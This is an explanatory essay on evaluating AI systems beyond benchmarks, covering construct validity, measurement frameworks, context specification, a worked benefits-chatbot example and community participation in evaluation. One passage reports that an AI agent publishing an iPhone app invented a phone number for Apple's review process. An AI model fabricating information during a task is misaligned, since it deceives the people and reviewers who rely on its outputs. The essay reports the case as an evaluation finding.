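# Socio-technical evaluation of AI models: qualitative and community-led methods beyond benchmarks

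## What benchmark scores show and what they leave out

Socio-technical evaluation means testing an AI system together with the people, purposes and institutions around it. Its methods include workshops, interviews, professional review and studies of everyday use. They supplement benchmarks, which are far more common. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to show that a new technique beats an old one.

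### How a benchmark works

A hypothetical benchmark of everyday arithmetic includes this question: "A patient has three boxes of 24 tablets and takes two tablets three times a day. How many days will the tablets last?" The benchmark's builders have stored the answer, 12. A program sends the question to a model and awards one point if the reply matches the stored answer. Under a strict rule, "twelve" earns nothing. The program does the same with 999 other questions, and the score is the share the model got right, so 870 points make 87%. With 1,000 questions, chance in the selection of questions can move such a score by about two percentage points either way, so a rival model's 86% would not show that the rival is worse.

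Once the question set exists, nobody has to read the replies. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers tend to see benchmarks as cheap and quick for this reason, and can run them repeatedly while they build a model. Outsiders can run the same questions under the same scoring rule and compare the results. Benchmarks had this appeal from the start, when IBM and DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, promoted shared data and scoring for speech recognition and machine translation in the mid-1980s. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) recounts that researchers who had been getting results about twice a year could then test a change every hour.

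How much people trust benchmark scores depends on what they need them for. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who work with AI in research, product development and policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. A very bad score could end a project (one engineer called it a "hammer blow"), but outside academic research a good score rarely settled whether to launch anything. Academics can publish on the strength of a higher score, but product teams need to know whether a model is good enough, which a ranking doesn't show. One interviewee compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person over time but much less useful for comparing two people's health. The sample was small, mostly male and entirely in the United States, so the study is better evidence of how practitioners reason than of how common that reasoning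 is.

### The vocabulary of measurement

Evaluators borrow most of their terms from psychology and the social sciences. A construct is the abstract quality that a test is meant to measure. For the tablets item, it might be arithmetic, "reasoning", or something more ambitious, such as usefulness to patients. Validity is how far the evidence supports an interpretation of a result, and construct validity is the part that concerns the link between the test and the construct. The same 87% score could be good evidence about arithmetic word problems and almost no evidence about whether patients can rely on the model.

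Reliability is how consistently an instrument gives the same result when someone applies it again. It does not guarantee validity, since the program that marks "twelve" as wrong will do so every time.

Ecological validity is how well findings from a test carry over to the real situation. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) borrows three dimensions of it from psychology: how close the setting is to the real one, how well the test material matches what people would meet there, and how well the measurement captures their actual response. The tablets item does poorly on all three. A real patient may have missed some doses, may not know how many tablets are in a box, and may really want to know whether to ring the pharmacy before a long weekend.

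Some questions have no single right answer to check an output against. Evaluators can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the output, such as "asks about missed doses" or "tells the patient to renew the prescription before the tablets run out". People can apply the rubric, or another AI model can serve as an automated judge. Qualitative methods, such as interviews and close reading of transcripts, depend on interpreting words and observed behavior.

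### From coal mines to language models

The word "socio-technical" comes from studies of British coal mining in the 1950s. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London compared ways of working in pits with different levels of mechanization. In some teams, every miner had several skills, and the members swapped shifts and split a common wage equally. The researchers treated the machinery and crew of each production unit as one socio-technical system.

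Computing researchers later took up the idea. In 2000 Mark Ackerman, writing about software for group work, argued that a gap will always remain between what people need in a given setting and what a technical system can do, because human activity is flexible and nuanced while computation is rigid. This is the socio-technical gap. Liao and Xiao want model evaluation to measure and help narrow it.

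Liao and Xiao's running example is a model that summarizes messages so that the user can answer them. The user needs a summary that covers the important points, reads easily and helps with writing the reply. The standard benchmark method compares the model's summary with one reference summary, perhaps written by an annotator who was told to be brief and extract the important information. A close match is weak evidence that the summary meets any of the user's needs. Paid raters do somewhat better because they can judge fluency, but they may be unable to judge whether the summary helps with the reply unless they know who is reading it and why. Field studies come closest to the real situation and usually cost the most. Liao and Xiao accept cheap tests for early work on a new algorithm, but they call it irresponsible for an organization to rely on them alone when it makes a model widely available.

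Even if evaluators set particular uses aside and measure general abilities, as an IQ test does, they still need evidence from real use to validate the measure. Responding to this comparison, Liao and Xiao say that test builders validate educational tests by how well they predict later success in life and work, and that the tests are still criticized for serving some people badly.

### The case against relying on scores alone

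In 2021, Raji and colleagues made an early and influential case against benchmarks presented as general. The leading examples at the time were ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE, a group of English-language tasks. They compared these benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* storybook that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. Grover walks through rooms for carrots and for things that can tickle you, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. They argued that any dataset is finite and comes from particular people in a particular place, whereas "language understanding" and "visual understanding" have no such limits. A high score therefore supports a claim about the tasks in the dataset and little beyond them.

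GLUE's creators chose its tasks from 30 proposals by colleagues, largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats, and without a theory of what understanding a language involves. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States. Raji and colleagues argued that larger datasets would not make either benchmark complete, though they supported keeping benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks. Their argument relied on two cases and did not establish how common these problems were.

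*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. The initial pool was 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and an AI model narrowed them further to 522. A team of 29 experts then screened the remaining papers by hand, selected the final 445, and answered a standard set of questions about each.

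| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Any definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| A contested definition, among those that gave one | 47.8% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Items chosen only for easy availability | 12.3% |
| Items chosen partly for easy availability | a further 27.0% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |

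The first two rows together show that roughly six benchmarks in ten had either no definition or one that experts would dispute. The choice of items also matters. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a benchmark that borrows those questions can't predict how a model handles large numbers.

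The review has its own limitations. Most papers had one main reviewer. For the 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. That is moderate, so the decimals in the table deserve little weight, but disagreement among reviewers is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one in statistical testing. The search also missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

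A benchmark that lacks an argument for its validity may still measure the right thing. *The Benchmark Trap*, a 2026 critique that cites the same review, goes too far in concluding that many benchmarks are "largely useless". Bean and colleagues themselves judge GSM8K, a popular set of school math problems, to be generally valid for testing school math, but they doubt that its scores are evidence of logical reasoning in general.

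Researchers can also use data to test whether benchmarks measure what they are named for. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed 48 of the benchmarks in detail. Two benchmarks that measure the same construct should rank the models similarly. Benchmarks for capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning did, but the rankings were often just as similar between a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark, as if both measured one general ability. For several safety constructs, including bias and the refusal of harmful requests, rankings from benchmarks of the same construct were often only weakly correlated, and some were negatively correlated.

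The most troubling case is BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. A typical item mentions that a man and a woman go to the gym together and then asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't tell us. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Yet this score is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model. Desai and colleagues also found that sharing an automated judge made two benchmarks more alike than sharing a construct did. They are careful about interpreting the weak agreement among safety tests, since it may come from poor tests or from "bias" covering several different things, and correlations can't show which.

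In the broadest survey of complaints about benchmarks, Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 critical studies from 2014 to 2024. They sort the problems into nine groups, including badly documented data, weak construct validity, commercial pressure, gaming of scores, tests that have become too easy for models, and unforeseen risks. One of the studies found that an image model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when images with drains were removed. Another study, from 2023, tested GPT-4 on easy problems from a programming contest site. The model regularly solved problems posted before September 5, 2021, but none of the later ones, which suggests that it had memorized the answers.

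Eriksson and colleagues conclude that policymakers cannot get the assurances they want from benchmarks alone, or even mainly from benchmarks. Their method supports that conclusion better than it would support a stronger one. They found papers by following citations from well-known critiques, so their review can show what kinds of faults benchmarks have but not how common they are. They also left out criticism of human-led evaluation, so their review does not show that the alternatives are sounder.

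### What better benchmarks can cure

Many of these faults have known remedies, so a defender of benchmarks can fairly argue for improving them. Builders can keep some questions secret and check whether models have already seen the rest. They can define the range of tasks first and sample from it, report margins of error, and test whether a strict answer format is lowering models' scores. Bean and colleagues put such steps into a checklist. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) also calls for publishing the results on each question, since outsiders can't examine validity from a total score. The BBQ finding shows the value of this kind of checking, and Desai and colleagues have released their data so that the builder of a new benchmark can run the same comparison at fairly low cost.

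These remedies deal with leaked questions, skewed samples, missing error bars and much of the trouble with formats. They are less help when people disagree about the construct itself. Statistics can't settle what counts as a harmful answer, or to whom it is harmful. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, propose a four-stage measurement framework, partly so that people with different perspectives can join the debate over such questions before anyone builds a test. Benchmark builders also can't work out what users need without consulting them. One study in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they wanted from AI. Most of the benchmarks missed those needs, and none covered the tasks that clinicians wanted most urgently. Once people have defined the construct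 and said what they need, a benchmark can reflect both.

Effects on users over time are harder to measure with a fixed set of questions. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reports a gap between good scores and real-world usefulness across 28 deployments in education, healthcare, software engineering and law. It defines usefulness as the change in what a person can do after sustained work with the system. To measure that change, an evaluator has to follow people for months. The 28 cases show that the gap occurs in different fields, but they don't show how often.

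Benchmark scores also leave out behavior that nobody thought to measure. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, and a pass-or-fail test would have recorded little else. When the researchers read the logs, they found that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's review process. The researchers also note that benchmarks can understate ability, for instance when an agent fails because a website requires proof that the user is human.

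The app experiment cost about $1,000 for one task, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that such tests are hard to repeat exactly and can't cleanly rank models. They want the tests used alongside benchmarks, which they still consider important for tracking progress. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) also criticize both approaches, fixed benchmarks for doubtful validity and case-by-case studies for rarely scaling up. People-centered methods most often lack the properties that made benchmarks popular, such as repeatability, clear rankings and scale.

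### Qualitative work that ends in numbers

Evaluations can combine qualitative judgment with numbers. Eriksson and colleagues call a benchmark quantitative if it runs without direct human involvement and qualitative if people take part as judges or questioners. By that definition, a qualitative test can still produce a score. In the review of 445 benchmarks, experts read texts and interpreted them with a codebook, a list of defined categories, and reported the main results as percentages. Hardy and colleagues turned 517 pages of interview transcripts into 521 labeled passages under 85 codes and counted how often each code came up. A group of patients could write the rubric for the tablets question, and an automated judge could then apply it to 10,000 replies.

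Even the most mechanical benchmark involves human judgment. Somebody decided that the right answer to the tablets question was 12 and that a reply advising the patient to call the pharmacy should get no credit.

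## Defining what is to be measured

The tablets question was easy to score because people agree on what makes an arithmetic answer correct. Evaluators need to define terms like "helpful" and "demeaning" before they build a test, because people disagree about what those terms mean.

### From a word to a number

Wallach and colleagues adapted their four-level framework from political science, which has long had to measure contested ideas such as democracy. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) sought a shared standard for quantitative and qualitative researchers, and a way to separate measurement problems from disputes about concepts.

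The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. Wallach and colleagues give the example of text that demeans social groups, which could cover any group and many kinds of insult.

The systematized concept is the explicit definition the evaluators choose. They might limit the groups to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then list the patterns of language that count, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable that records how often the pattern occurs in an output. As part of the definition, the evaluators also choose how to combine the indicators, in this case by adding them up.

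The measurement instrument is whatever produces the values, such as annotators with a written guide, a trained classifier, or a scoring rule. Automated judges are also instruments, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines them with the same framework.

The measurements are the resulting counts or scores. Evaluators then check their validity and may revise the instrument or the definition based on what they find.

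Many benchmark builders create a test without first defining precisely what it should measure. Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping. Both come with only a broad definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to rely on their own definitions. One worker might have counted a factually true generalization about a group as a stereotype while another did not, and nobody can tell from the final score which view prevailed.

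### Who can join the debate about meaning

People without technical training can challenge a written definition. For example, a disabled person can read a list of demeaning patterns and object that it omits a familiar one, but would struggle to find the same omission in a classifier's code, where it affects the score just as much. Wallach and colleagues therefore want users, policymakers and members of marginalized communities to take part while the definition can still be changed. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) involve community members at this stage in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*.

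Technical teams also need to debate what to measure. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. One interviewee had called a meeting about what to evaluate and found that colleagues "were all talking about completely different things". The group settled on "groundedness", meaning that the answer is based on the customer's documents, because people rejected it less than the other options.

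Defining a concept can never be completely separated from measuring it. Costs and practical difficulties force evaluators to revise definitions, and the choice of annotators affects what a score means as well as how much it costs to produce. Claimants might secure agreement that advice must be usable, but an engineer might then score usability by checking for a web link. The people who helped write the definition should therefore see some scored examples before anyone relies on the scores.

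### Context specification

A definition of "helpful" also depends on who needs help, and with what. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) sets out a procedure for finding this out before choosing a metric. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure the first of six stages in its proposed process for evaluating AI in real settings.

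The team first gathers the facts of the setting:

- who will decide on the system, use it, oversee it or feel its effects
- what the system is for, including foreseeable uses outside its purpose
- the constraints and habits of the workplace
- existing documents and logs, and the rules that apply

The team then uses interviews, workshops, surveys and document reviews to learn what people hope for and fear. It groups these priorities and turns each into a defined construct. For each construct, it makes possible harms specific by describing a linking mechanism, a plausible path from the system's behavior to an effect on people.

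Holmes and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a publicly owned rail operator that wants AI to rank job applicants and a chatbot to answer recruiters' questions about them. Someone asks whether employees are relying on the tool too much and losing skills. That concern becomes the construct "over-reliance". The mechanism is that recruiters with many applications and little time accept the names at the top. Possible evidence includes how often recruiters override the ranking and whether they read the application or the chatbot's summary first, which a test of the model alone could not show.

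The procedure produces a Context Brief, which records the people involved, the decisions they face, the constraints, the mechanisms and the remaining uncertainties. The brief links each priority to a construct and possible indicators but does not set final metrics. It also separates questions that a computer-only test can answer from those that require on-site observation.

The rail operator is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure still needs trials under real budgets and staffing. It also requires decent records, which many organizations don't keep. A language model can summarize policies and suggest topics, but informal workarounds and time pressure seldom appear in documents, so the team usually has to ask people about them.

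### A worked example: benefits advice

Suppose a city council is piloting a chatbot that answers questions about housing and disability benefits. The council wants to know whether the chatbot is helpful to claimants. The details and figures in this example are invented.

The evaluators interview claimants, welfare-rights advisers and call-center staff. Managers want fewer phone calls, while claimants are afraid of missing a deadline or losing money because of bad advice. The advisers describe a harm the managers had not considered. When someone asks whether people with jobs can get help with rent, the chatbot replies that it depends on income, and the person takes this as a no and never applies. Nobody complains, so the council never hears about it.

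**Background concept.** "Helpful" could mean polite, quick, accurate, easy to read or likely to get the claimant the right money. The managers' definition can conflict with the claimants'. For example, managers may take fewer phone calls as a sign of helpfulness, but calls also fall when claimants give up.

**Systematized concept.** After two workshops, the group agrees that a conversation is helpful if it enables the claimant to take the right next step in time. It chooses four yes-or-no indicators:

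1. Everything the chatbot says about entitlement is correct for the facts given.
2. The chatbot asks for any missing fact that would change the advice.
3. It gives the next step and any deadline.
4. A claimant who reads the conversation can say what to do next.

All four conditions must hold. The group does not add up points, because a clear, friendly conversation that gives the wrong deadline is not helpful. It leaves out politeness and speed, and records that decision.

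**Measurement instrument.** Two advisers independently judge the first three indicators, using a guide with examples and counterexamples, and a third settles disagreements. For the fourth, a claimant from outside the project reads the conversation and explains what they would do, and an adviser checks the answer. In a trial on 30 conversations, the advisers disagree about whether "contact the council" is a next step. The claimants say it counts only if the chatbot gives a phone number and opening hours, so the group amends the definition.

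*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) offers a useful template in which a measurement is the amount of a concept in a population of instances. The council wants to know what share of claimants' conversations were helpful in ordinary use during a three-month pilot. This population excludes staff tests and deliberate attacks. The evaluators draw 400 conversations at random and find that 248 meet all four criteria, which gives an estimate of 62% with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

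| Indicator | Conversations that met it |
|---|---|
| Correct on entitlement | 88% |
| Asked for missing facts | 71% |
| Gave next step and deadline | 80% |
| Claimant could say what to do | 83% |

The chatbot's most common failure is asking too few questions, so the developers can start by working on that. The figures don't cover claimants who never opened the chatbot.

Sampling would have been harder before the pilot. Wallach and colleagues point out that evaluators can't simply replay users' messages from an older system, because what people type depends on the replies they have already received. Evaluators could use simulated users instead, but they must first check that the simulated users behave like real ones.

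### Planning the validity evidence

The 62% could be precise and still be a poor measure of helpfulness. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of validity evidence. Face validity means the measure looks reasonable, and hypothesis validity means the results fit what people already know about the concept. The council should plan a check in advance for each of the other five.

*Content validity* depends on whether the definition includes the important parts of the concept and whether the instrument follows the definition. The council can show the four indicators and a dozen conversations to claimants who did not help write them, and ask what is missing. In the example of demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues imagine such reviewers pointing out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

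*Convergent validity* is agreement with another validated measure. An advice agency could test for this by applying its established audit of human advisers' work to 60 of the same conversations. If the verdicts differ although both instruments use the same definition, the scoring is at fault. If the definitions also differ, the evaluators have to work out whether the definitions or the scoring caused the disagreement.

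*Discriminant validity* means that the measure does not simply track something else. The council can test whether longer or friendlier replies get better verdicts, paying particular attention to conversations that were friendly but wrong. BBQ, a bias test, does badly on this check because its rankings resembled those of reasoning tests.

A measure has *predictive validity* if it predicts related events outside the test. Two months later, the council can check whether claimants who had helpful conversations were more likely to submit a complete application on time. It should compare people with similar questions, because a simple case makes both good advice and a successful claim more likely.

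*Consequential validity* covers the effects of measuring. If the council makes the 62% a target, developers may program the chatbot to turn away difficult cases, which would raise the score and leave the neediest claimants without advice. The council can check after three months whether the share of difficult cases has fallen.

*Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) adds a check from economists' surveys of what people would pay for something. Even without a true answer to compare against, a researcher can predict what should change a response and what shouldn't. For instance, people should value a larger good at least as highly as a smaller one that it contains. The council could check whether the verdict changes when the deadline is deleted from a good conversation, and whether it stays the same when only the claimant's name is changed.

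No general rule sets how much of this evidence is enough. Wallach and colleagues call for more when the stakes are high, and for new checks whenever someone uses an instrument in a new context. Another city with different benefit rules would have to recheck the council's scoring guide before adopting it.

### The objection about time

A product team may object that it can't spend weeks on a definition when the underlying model could change next month. Van der Maden and colleagues found evidence of this pressure in their interviews with 19 practitioners. Thirteen had trouble deciding what to measure or what counted as good, and one said that some teams launch without evaluating at all. Twelve started with informal "vibe checks", trying the product and trusting their impressions. The *CIRCLE* proposal, which advocates fuller evaluation, acknowledges that its own process is slower than automated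 testing and may require more resources than a single team has.

Wallach and colleagues reply that a team can use the framework without consulting anyone, and that writing down assumptions takes little work for people who have already thought about them. They still recommend outside advice when the concept is closely tied to people's lives and the stakes are high.

Skipping the definition also causes problems. In the same interviews, 17 of the 19 practitioners had trouble turning results into improvements. The team that chose groundedness had no plan for a score of 0.5, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. Van der Maden and colleagues attribute much of the wider problem to the many interacting parts of these products, which a better definition would not fix. But a team can decide in advance what it will do about a low score, and separate indicators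 make the fault easier to find.

AI can also produce a first draft of a definition, which is useful mainly as something for real people to correct. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 model define hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, once from a single prompt and once through a longer process with simulated experts. For each concept, one human expert, who was also a co-author, rated the results from 1 to 5. For empathy, the single prompt scored 4 for clarity and the longer process scored 1. For hate-based rhetoric, both scored 1, as did a definition the researchers had adapted from published work. Some of the AI's definitions were circular, such as defining the race category as "references to groups by race and ethnicity". The study did not test whether the drafts led to better scoring. Agarwal and colleagues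 say that simulated experts cannot replace affected communities.

The objection applies more strongly to long field studies than to writing a definition. A low-stakes product may need only a one-page definition, which remains useful when the model changes. The council could replace its chatbot's model and apply the same four indicators the next day. Bad benefits advice can cost people their rent money, so the chatbot justifies the workshops too.

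### Choosing the method

Clarifying the construct and its linking mechanism greatly narrows the choice of method. Holmes and colleagues say that studying over-reliance under time pressure requires workplace observation, while a computer-only test can be enough for behavior that doesn't depend on the user. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) similarly match benchmarks to questions about a system's immediate output. They match field tests, in which people use the system over several sessions, to questions about how people adapt to it.

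An ordinary benchmark is the right choice when people agree on the correct answers and the result doesn't depend on who is asking. The council could store 200 questions about current payment rates and run them after every update. Interviewing claimants about those rates would waste their time. Benchmarks also help narrow a long list of models. Several teams in the interviews used public leaderboards for this, though none ran a comprehensive benchmark suite on its finished product.

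When nobody yet knows what could go wrong, evaluators have to explore before they can firmly define what to measure. In *Shifting the AI Evaluation Lens*, Schwartz suggests repeated field tests to refine a rough idea of over-reliance before measuring it at scale. Public red teaming, in which members of the public try to make a system fail, can also reveal harms that its developers missed. Many evaluations need more than one method. For example, ARIA, a program of the US standards agency NIST, combines model testing, red teaming and field testing.

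| What the evaluators need to know | Suitable method | Example for the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms has nobody thought of? | Public red teaming, open-ended interviews | How could its advice cost someone money? |
| Does the output meet an agreed standard of quality? | Rubric, applied by people or a validated automated judge | Do its conversations meet the four criteria? |
| What changes when people use it? | Field test, long-term study | Do more eligible people apply on time? |
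| Is it adequate for professional work? | Tests and case review by practitioners | Would a welfare-rights adviser approve the advice? |
| Which model is best at a well-defined task? | Benchmark | Which of six models is most accurate on payment rates? |

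## Choosing who takes part

In the benefits example, the managers, advisers and claimants each noticed different problems with the chatbot. If the council had consulted only one of these groups, it would have defined "helpful" differently and reached a different score.

### Professional knowledge and lived experience

*Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (Kahn and Kohli, 2024) distinguishes domain experts, who have professional training, from experiential experts, who live with a situation or are close to someone who does. In the paper's analogy of airplane design, engineers judge whether the structure is strong enough, passengers judge whether the cabin is comfortable, and neither group should do the other's job.

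During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government used mobile-phone records and machine learning to decide who would receive cash payments. Specialists had written about surveillance, consent and the risk that someone could identify people from the records. Research in rural Togo found that villagers worried more about what a spouse or neighbor might find out.

Participants who seem to have no opinion may have been asked the wrong question. In the first interviews in Togo, the researchers asked villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone data and often got blank stares. When they later explained the records with pictures and stories, and asked how people would feel if their household, their village or the government saw their data, people had a lot to say.

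The council's four indicators already divide the work between claimants and advisers. Claimants can be wrong about the rules, and advisers read benefit letters so often that they are poor judges of whether a newcomer would understand one.

Evaluators can also approach organizations that speak for the people affected. *Testing LLMs in a sandbox isn't responsible*, a 2025 abstract from Brown University's research center CNTR, recommends working with civil-society organizations and domain experts because they know the most about local use. It acknowledges that these methods might not scale or generalize. An advice charity sees enough cases to notice patterns that no single claimant could, and unlike a claimant, it has no benefits to lose if it criticizes the council. However, it knows only the people who come to it, and it may depend on the council for money. The council could recruit some claimants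 through the charity and others elsewhere.

### Sampling and saturation

In purposive sampling, evaluators pick people for their relevant experience. The council might look for claimants who are deaf, work irregular hours or have abandoned a claim. This is a good way to find problems, but it can't show how common they are.

In quota sampling, evaluators set a number for each group, such as 20 tenants over 65, and accept volunteers until they reach it. The sample can match the population on age and sex but still contain too many people with free time.

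Random sampling gives everyone on a list a known chance of selection. Evaluators can use the sample to make estimates for the whole list if most of the people selected take part. A random sample of 100 claimants would include only about two people from a group that makes up 2% of the total, so evaluators often recruit extra members of small groups and adjust the overall figures. A list of claimants also leaves out the people the advisers were worried about, who were eligible but never applied.

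People in a large representative sample can contribute their own statements as well as answer poll questions. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) asked a representative sample of the US public what a chatbot should achieve or avoid in sensitive conversations, including those about mental health. Participants submitted more than 1,000 statements. Not everyone voted on every statement, so the public opinion recorded in the study combines real votes with the researchers' predictions of the missing ones.

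How many people a study needs depends on the claim it will support. A percentage estimated from 100 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, twice the margin for the council's 400 conversations. Interviewers more often aim for saturation, the point at which new interviews stop producing new themes.

Saturation is a reasonable ground for ending interviews with similar people about the same questions. It doesn't show how common a theme is or that a different group would have nothing to add. Interviews can also reach saturation before a rare problem comes up. If one claimant in 20 has a particular problem, 20 randomly chosen interviews have a 36% chance of missing it, and it takes about 60 to reduce that chance to 5%. Saturation also depends on how broadly the analysts define themes, because a broad theme such as "trouble with deadlines" hides differences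 that would otherwise count as new. A team that claims saturation should therefore say whom it interviewed and when the last new theme appeared. Kahn and Kohli don't settle how many experts of each type are enough.

### Consent, pay and control of the data

Before agreeing to take part, people need to know what they will see, who will read their answers and whether a developer may train a model on them. They also need a deadline for withdrawing, since answers are hard to remove from a published report or a trained model. Claimants may fear that criticism will affect their benefits, so someone outside the benefits office should recruit them.

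Pay varies widely. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) notes that a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. It is unclear how this affects who signs up. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study of what four communities wanted from chatbots, paid $75 an hour. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) recommends compensation to keep participation from becoming extractive, with researchers taking people's knowledge and giving little back. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) points out that recruiting extra members of a small group also gives that group more of the work. If the council pays claimants to take part, the payment could also reduce their benefits.

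The council should also agree with participants on who owns the transcripts. In the STELA study, participants identified themselves by two letters, and the researchers stored the recordings only temporarily. Other researchers can request the sample conversations and the coded data. These arrangements protect individuals but leave control of the data with the researchers. A claimants' group could instead keep the transcripts and let the council use them for evaluation but not for training. That isn't necessarily safer, because some claimants may care most about keeping things from people they know, as the villagers in Togo did.

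Participants should see the findings while there is still time to correct them. In STELA, outside experts checked whether the researchers' rules reflected what participants had said. The council could ask the claimants themselves whether its findings reflect what they said, and later tell them what it changed and what it decided against changing.

### From rating outputs to deciding what to test

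| What participants do | In the council's evaluation | What the council still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rate finished outputs | Claimants score conversations | The criteria and the conversations |
| Set the criteria | Claimants define "helpful" | Which situations to test |
| Choose what to test | Claimants add the case of the worker who never applies for help with rent | What to do about the results |
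| Share control over the results | Claimants vote on whether the pilot continues | Only what it has reserved in advance |

STELA asked participants to discuss a chatbot's replies as well as rate them, but it did not give them control. Between December 2022 and March 2023, Bergman and colleagues held eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States. Each group was drawn from one of four communities, which were women, Latina/o/x, African American and Southeast Asian people. Experts first listed themes in hateful speech against each community. The researchers then had a language model generate conversations on those themes and chose ambiguous ones. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies in these conversations were, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator, and rated them again.

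Each community had two sessions, with different people in each. In the first, the moderator asked participants what was missing from the themes, and the researchers used the answers to prepare conversations for the second. So participants influenced what the study tested, although the researchers still selected the conversations and wrote the rules.

The discussions produced 38 rules for chatbots. Bergman and colleagues sorted these into categories and compared them with developers' published rules for three models, Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. Impartiality made up 21% of the category labels for the community rules, 4% for Sparrow's and none for the other two. Avoiding harm made up 11% of the labels for the community rules and 30% to 73% for the developers' rules.

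Participants also wanted answers to include sources and express less certainty. In one conversation, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in industry ruled out a scholarship. A participant wanted it to say that it couldn't tell whether the engineer was eligible, and to refer the engineer to someone who could.

The percentages are weaker evidence than the participants' reasons. The researchers had left out the most toxic conversations, so participants had less reason to propose rules against blatant harm. The material also concerned speech about their communities, so the absence of rules about long-term AI risks is little evidence of whether they cared about those risks. Bergman and colleagues say the process was not fully deliberative, since nobody had to reach a consensus, and not fully participatory either. They did not test whether the community's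 rules make a chatbot less harmful.

Evaluators can hand over more of the choice by starting from people's own questions, as in the Samiksha test set.

### Evidence that the choice changes results

Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) collected more than 65,000 judgments from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia for *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*. Each image showed an everyday object, such as a car, a cooking pot or a storefront, and one person from each region looked at it. Some images were real photographs and others came from two image generators. For part of the study, annotators said which regions the object and background could come from.

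Local people were more likely than outsiders to recognize real photographs of their region as representative. Results for generated images were mixed, but outsiders often accepted stereotypes that local people rejected, such as rural scenes with rudimentary infrastructure for Africa and Southeast Asia, or meat and potatoes for Europe. In a small follow-up survey, an annotator in Europe explained that in Africa the "houses were not developed".

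Hall and colleagues recommend recruiting both insiders and outsiders, because the contrast can expose stereotypes. They also warn against majority votes. With one annotator per region, two outsiders could always outvote the only local person.

Demographic differences don't appear in every task. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) asked people to rate scenarios of AI harm for severity, magnitude and plausibility, and found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups. But the raters hardly agreed with one another, with an average reliability of 0.07 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. So much disagreement between individuals could hide a modest difference between groups. It also suggests that recruiting one person from each group would have revealed little.

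### Replacing participants with language models

Recruiting people is slow, so some researchers ask a language model to answer as a member of the group instead. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this with 23 models and the judgments of 971 people, who had rated tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness or workplace emails for politeness on a five-point scale. The researchers compared the distribution of each group's ratings with the model's, first without giving the model a profile and then after telling it to answer as a member of that group. Their similarity score is 1 when the distributions match perfectly and 0 when all the group's ratings are at one end of the scale and all the model's are at the other.

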